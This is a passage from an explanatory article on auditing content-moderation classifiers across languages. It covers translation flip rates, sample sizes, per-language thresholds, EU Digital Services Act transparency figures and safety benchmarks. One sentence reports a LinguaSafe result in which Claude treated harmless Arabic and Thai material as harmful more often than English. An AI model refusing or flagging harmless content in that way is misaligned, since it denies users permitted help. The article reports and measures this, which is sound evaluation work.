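| The classifier and native readers apply the same policy to the same text | The classifier's error |

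In every row but the top one, only disagreement beyond the repeat rate counts as evidence.

The reader's standard is the hardest to isolate, because native English readers and native Hindi readers never label the same text. Bilingual readers can label both versions. If they find "My landlord is a donkey" and its Hindi translation equally rude, but the English panel labels the original an insult and the Hindi panel doesn't label the translation one, the panels probably have different standards. Bilingual readers may not be typical, so auditors should also check how often those readers agree with each native panel on texts in that panel's language.

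Readers have to label both the posts where the classifier's label changed and those where it stayed the same. For example, an audit might use 1,000 posts in English and Hindi and treat the majority verdict of native readers applying the policy as the correct label.

| | Correct label unchanged | Correct label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label unchanged | 820 | 30 |
| Classifier's label changed | 90 | 60 |

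The flip rate is 15%, but in 60 of the 150 flips the correct label changed too, so the classifier may have been right both times. It must have mislabelled one version of each of the 90 posts where only its own label changed (bottom left) and each of the 30 where only the correct label changed (top right). An audit that examined only flips would miss those 30. To save money, readers could label every flip and a random sample of the other posts, as long as the auditors weight the sample to represent all of those other posts.

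### How many posts

For a flip rate p measured on n independent posts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a true flip rate of 15%, 125 posts give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about 1,225 posts.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues tested the effect of the choice of translator on 125 posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results differed by only three posts between its own translations and Google's, too few to show that the choice between those two matters. The much higher rates with NLLB-200 are harder to dismiss because they appeared in all three models.

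The excess flip rate needs a larger sample because repeat disagreement also has a margin of error. If the flip rate is 15%, repeat disagreement is 5% and the two are uncorrelated, a 2-point margin on the difference requires about 1,680 posts. Measuring both on the same posts often reduces that number, since difficult posts tend to raise both rates.

Missed harm is more expensive to measure. The table assumes that 2% of posts are harmful and that the classifier misses 20% of those.

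| Random posts | Margin on a 15% flip rate | Harmful posts in the sample | Margin on a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 6.3 points | 2 or 3 | Too few to estimate |
| 1,225 | 2.0 points | About 25 | 16 points |
| 12,300 | 0.6 points | About 246 | 5 points |

Most auditors can't pay people to read 12,300 posts in every language. They can instead sample high-scoring posts more heavily and weight the results to match the platform's mix of posts. They still have to include plenty of low-scoring posts, because the harmful posts a classifier misses are among them.

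These numbers apply to each language separately. They also assume that the posts are independent, which template-built test cases are not. If each template produces ten cases that always receive the same label, 1,000 cases provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

### What should be equal

An auditor could ask for equal labels, equal scores, equal rates of missed harm or equal rates of wrongful flags. These can conflict.

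Equal labels are the easiest to check but the least informative, since a classifier can make the same mistake in every language. Requiring equal scores has the same weakness, and small differences in score matter only near a threshold. Both checks are useful for finding faults, but how often the classifier leaves abuse up and how often it flags harmless posts matter more to users.

Those two error rates can move in opposite directions, which a single overall safety score would hide. Mustafa and Wu cite a LinguaSafe result in which Claude was less prone to unsafe behaviour in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more prone to treating harmless material as harmful.

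Even if a classifier has the same error rates in two languages, the users it flags in one may be much more likely to have done nothing wrong. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful posts and flags 5% of harmless ones in both languages. If 10% of posts in the first language are harmful, 67% of its flags there are correct. If 1% of posts in the second language are harmful, only 15% of its flags there are correct.

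Label quality also affects comparisons between languages. Mustafa and Wu discuss a hate speech competition where the best system's F1 was 0.85 in Bodo, a language of northeast India with few digital resources, and 0.81 in English. Annotators had also agreed much more in Bodo, with a kappa of 0.63 against 0.37 in English. The organizers partly credit the carefully built dataset for the higher F1, so the score doesn't show that the technology handles Bodo better than English.

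### One threshold and unequal errors

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 English posts and their Hindi translations, and 100 posts are harmful in both languages. These figures are invented.

| Language | Threshold | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 10 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| Hindi | 0.50 | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 |
| Hindi | 0.40 | 25 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
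| Hindi | 0.25 | 10 of 100 | 162 of 900 |

With a single threshold of 0.50, Hindi speakers see four times as much missed abuse. Lowering the Hindi threshold to 0.40 equalizes wrongful flags, and lowering it to 0.25 equalizes missed harm. No threshold does both, because the classifier is worse at telling harmful Hindi posts from harmless ones. Subtracting each language's average score has the same effect as moving its threshold, so it can't fix this either.

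Separate thresholds may be needed because the same score may mean different things in different languages, as Perspective's scores did in German and English. A uniform cut-off can also penalize people for writing in an unfamiliar way. Mustafa and Wu cite tests of filters that block text that is statistically unusual according to a language model, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones.

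Separate thresholds have practical drawbacks. Setting them requires a good sample of labelled posts in each language, and a threshold based on 25 harmful posts could easily be far off. The system also has to identify the language first, which is difficult for a code-switched post like *Mera landlord gadha hai*. If one language has a more lenient threshold, abusive users can switch to that language. A company might also adjust a threshold until its error rates look fair instead of paying for a better classifier.

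A more principled objection is that equalizing an error rate with English would make the system worse overall for Hindi speakers if a missed insult and a wrongful flag are equally bad. In the table, the 0.50 threshold produces 58 total errors, the fewest of the three Hindi options, compared with 70 and 172 for the others. If a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful flag, the 0.40 threshold is the best of the three.

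More generally, suppose scores were perfectly calibrated in every language, so that 70% of posts with a score of 0.7 were harmful. The cheapest policy would be to flag any post whose score exceeds

cost of a wrongful flag ÷ (cost of a wrongful flag + cost of a miss)

This formula does not depend on the language, so a single threshold would be best everywhere if each type of error did the same harm in every language. Error rates could still be unequal, because a classifier that is worse at processing Hindi would give more Hindi posts uncertain scores. Someone who objects to this inequality in itself has to accept more errors in total to reduce it.

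Classifier scores are often poorly calibrated outside English, so a separate threshold for each language is reasonable if there are several hundred harmful posts and plenty of harmless ones to set it with. If there are too few, sending uncertain posts to human reviewers is safer than guessing a threshold.

### A single rule or local judgment

All of these error rates depend on which labels count as correct, and better measurement won't settle that. Some people want a platform to apply the same rule everywhere, while others want each community's judgment to determine the label.

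| Case | Errors under a single rule | Errors under local judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Majorities in Britain and Australia call a post about Malays hateful, but Singapore's majority doesn't | Any panel that departs from the correct reading of the policy is wrong | No panel is wrong, but a classifier that gives the post one label everywhere is |
| Only German readers recognize an allusion to the Cologne assaults | Readers elsewhere who missed a relevant fact are wrong | Each panel is right about its own audience |
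| Indonesians object to a kind of post that the policy doesn't mention | Leaving it up is correct | Leaving it up is a miss |

Supporters of a single rule can argue that it is predictable. People know what they may post, and two users who write the same thing get the same treatment. A single rule can also protect minorities in regions where most people think abuse of them is normal, since a majority vote there would label the abuse harmless.

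It is also unclear who belongs to a community. Spanish and Arabic are each spoken in many countries, and people within a country disagree. In the study of English posts in five countries, random panels of mixed nationality also disagreed, so a local judgment may partly reflect which five people happened to answer.

The opposing argument is that a supposedly universal rule reflects the language and politics of a particular place. Meta applied the same rule to *shaheed* everywhere, but based that rule on an English word. Mustafa and Wu report that most safety benchmarks take their harm categories from Western policy debates. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, adds seven local categories, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. A classifier could follow a Western policy perfectly and still miss the harms in all seven categories.

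Local categories can also be used to suppress speech. A government might welcome a list of harms that includes separatism, even though peaceful separatists would object. Evidence that a community has a different standard is not enough reason for a platform to enforce it.

Part of the dispute goes away if the rule refers to local facts. "Remove words that speakers use to demean people for their ethnicity" is a single rule, but applying it requires knowing how people use a word in Jakarta or Cologne. Mustafa and Wu similarly argue that the expression of harm varies between communities without harm itself being culturally relative. The dispute remains when people all understand a post but disagree about whether to allow it, as with mockery of a religion or a king.

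Auditors can separate classifier errors from disagreements with the policy by having half of each panel of native speakers apply the written policy and the other half give their own opinions. If a classifier misses 12% of harmful posts by the policy's standard and 25% by the community's, retraining it on the policy labels can fix at most the 12%. The rest is disagreement with the policy, which the company has to defend or change. For enforcement, auditors should use the policy labels to define classifier errors, since users can read the policy and appeal if the company misapplies it.

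### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes part of such an audit compulsory. In the Council of the European Union's text, Article 15 requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) to break these figures down by official language and report at least every six months.

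The Act doesn't specify whether to use one threshold or several. Article 14 requires companies to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and requires very large platforms to publish those terms in the official languages of every member state they serve. That suggests one set of rules in many translations, although what is illegal can differ between countries.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template that very large platforms had to use for data from July 2025. They must report accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violating content that the system caught). The figures should be separate for each classifier.

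The template calls for "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because the missed posts are still online. It also has no separate category for mixed or romanized text. A post counts under its predominant language, or under both languages if the violation concerns them equally. The template leaves out Arabic and Russian, which many EU residents use online, because they aren't official languages of any member state.

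### What the reports disclose

The first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission welcomed them as a way to compare platforms in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms and found them difficult to compare.

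Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. The paper is unclear about LinkedIn, whose figures it describes in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as broken down by country. Figures by country are a poor substitute for figures by language, since one country can have several languages, as Belgium does with its three official ones.

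The table shows the overall figures for the second half of 2025. The last column is a new calculation from the other three. If all three figures describe the same set of content, the share of that content that broke the rules must be

violating share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
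| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Rounding makes the last column approximate, but the differences are far too large for that to explain them. YouTube seems to have measured its system on ordinary content and TikTok on content that nearly all broke the rules, so their recall figures aren't comparable. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of content. They may be averages over different classifiers or countries.

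YouTube's figures also show why accuracy is a bad measure when harm is rare. Its system caught about one violation in 700, yet its accuracy was 98.92%. If about 1.1% of the content broke the rules, a system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy.

Meta also publishes worldwide figures outside the EU process. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. A worldwide average can hide a serious problem in one language. If precision were 50% in a language with 5% of all removals and 93% everywhere else, the average would still be about 91%.

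Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations, and considers the Act's independent audits, under Article 37, one of its most significant innovations. Even simple counts warrant caution. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the EU's public database contains only 0.15 million.

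Reliable figures for each language would show how well the system works on what Danish and Greek users write, which a regulator needs to know. They would not explain the differences between the languages, because Danish and Greek users post about different things. To find out why the system works worse in Greek, researchers would need to test it on the same posts in both languages. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, so outside researchers might be able to run such a test.

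### Benchmarks extended by translation

Auditors without access to platform data usually turn to public benchmarks. In the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only five systematically measured wrongful flags or refusals, and 18 made no real provision for dialect or code-switching. Only one had been used in a production system.

Only two of the 37 benchmarks in the wider review are translated entirely from English, while 25 combine translated, synthetic and native material. Mustafa and Wu recommend a minimum amount of native writing in each language but don't say how much. The crossed design suggests that at least half should be native, so that auditors can compare the two directions of translation.

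The scores behind the review are rough. When Wu independently rescored 12 of the benchmarks, she and Mustafa gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time. Agreement was especially low on how much of a benchmark was native writing, with a kappa of 0.21. They then tightened the definitions and revised the scores. Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that the review can't show that better benchmarks lead to better moderation.

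### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit need enough detail to tell a faulty classifier from a bad translation or a contested rule. At a minimum, the auditors should give:

- the classifier's version, the test dates, the thresholds and the number of runs per text
- the policy, the language in which readers saw it, and where those readers live
- the source and original language of the posts, who translated them, and how many the auditors discarded
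- repeat disagreement, separately for people and for the classifier
- counts of missed harm and wrongful flags in each language and script, with margins of error
- the same counts against readers' own opinions
- examples of flips, including some that the auditors couldn't explain

Auditors should publish the individual labels wherever privacy and safety allow. Anyone who prefers a different threshold, or disagrees about whose judgment counts, could then recalculate the error rates without repeating the audit.
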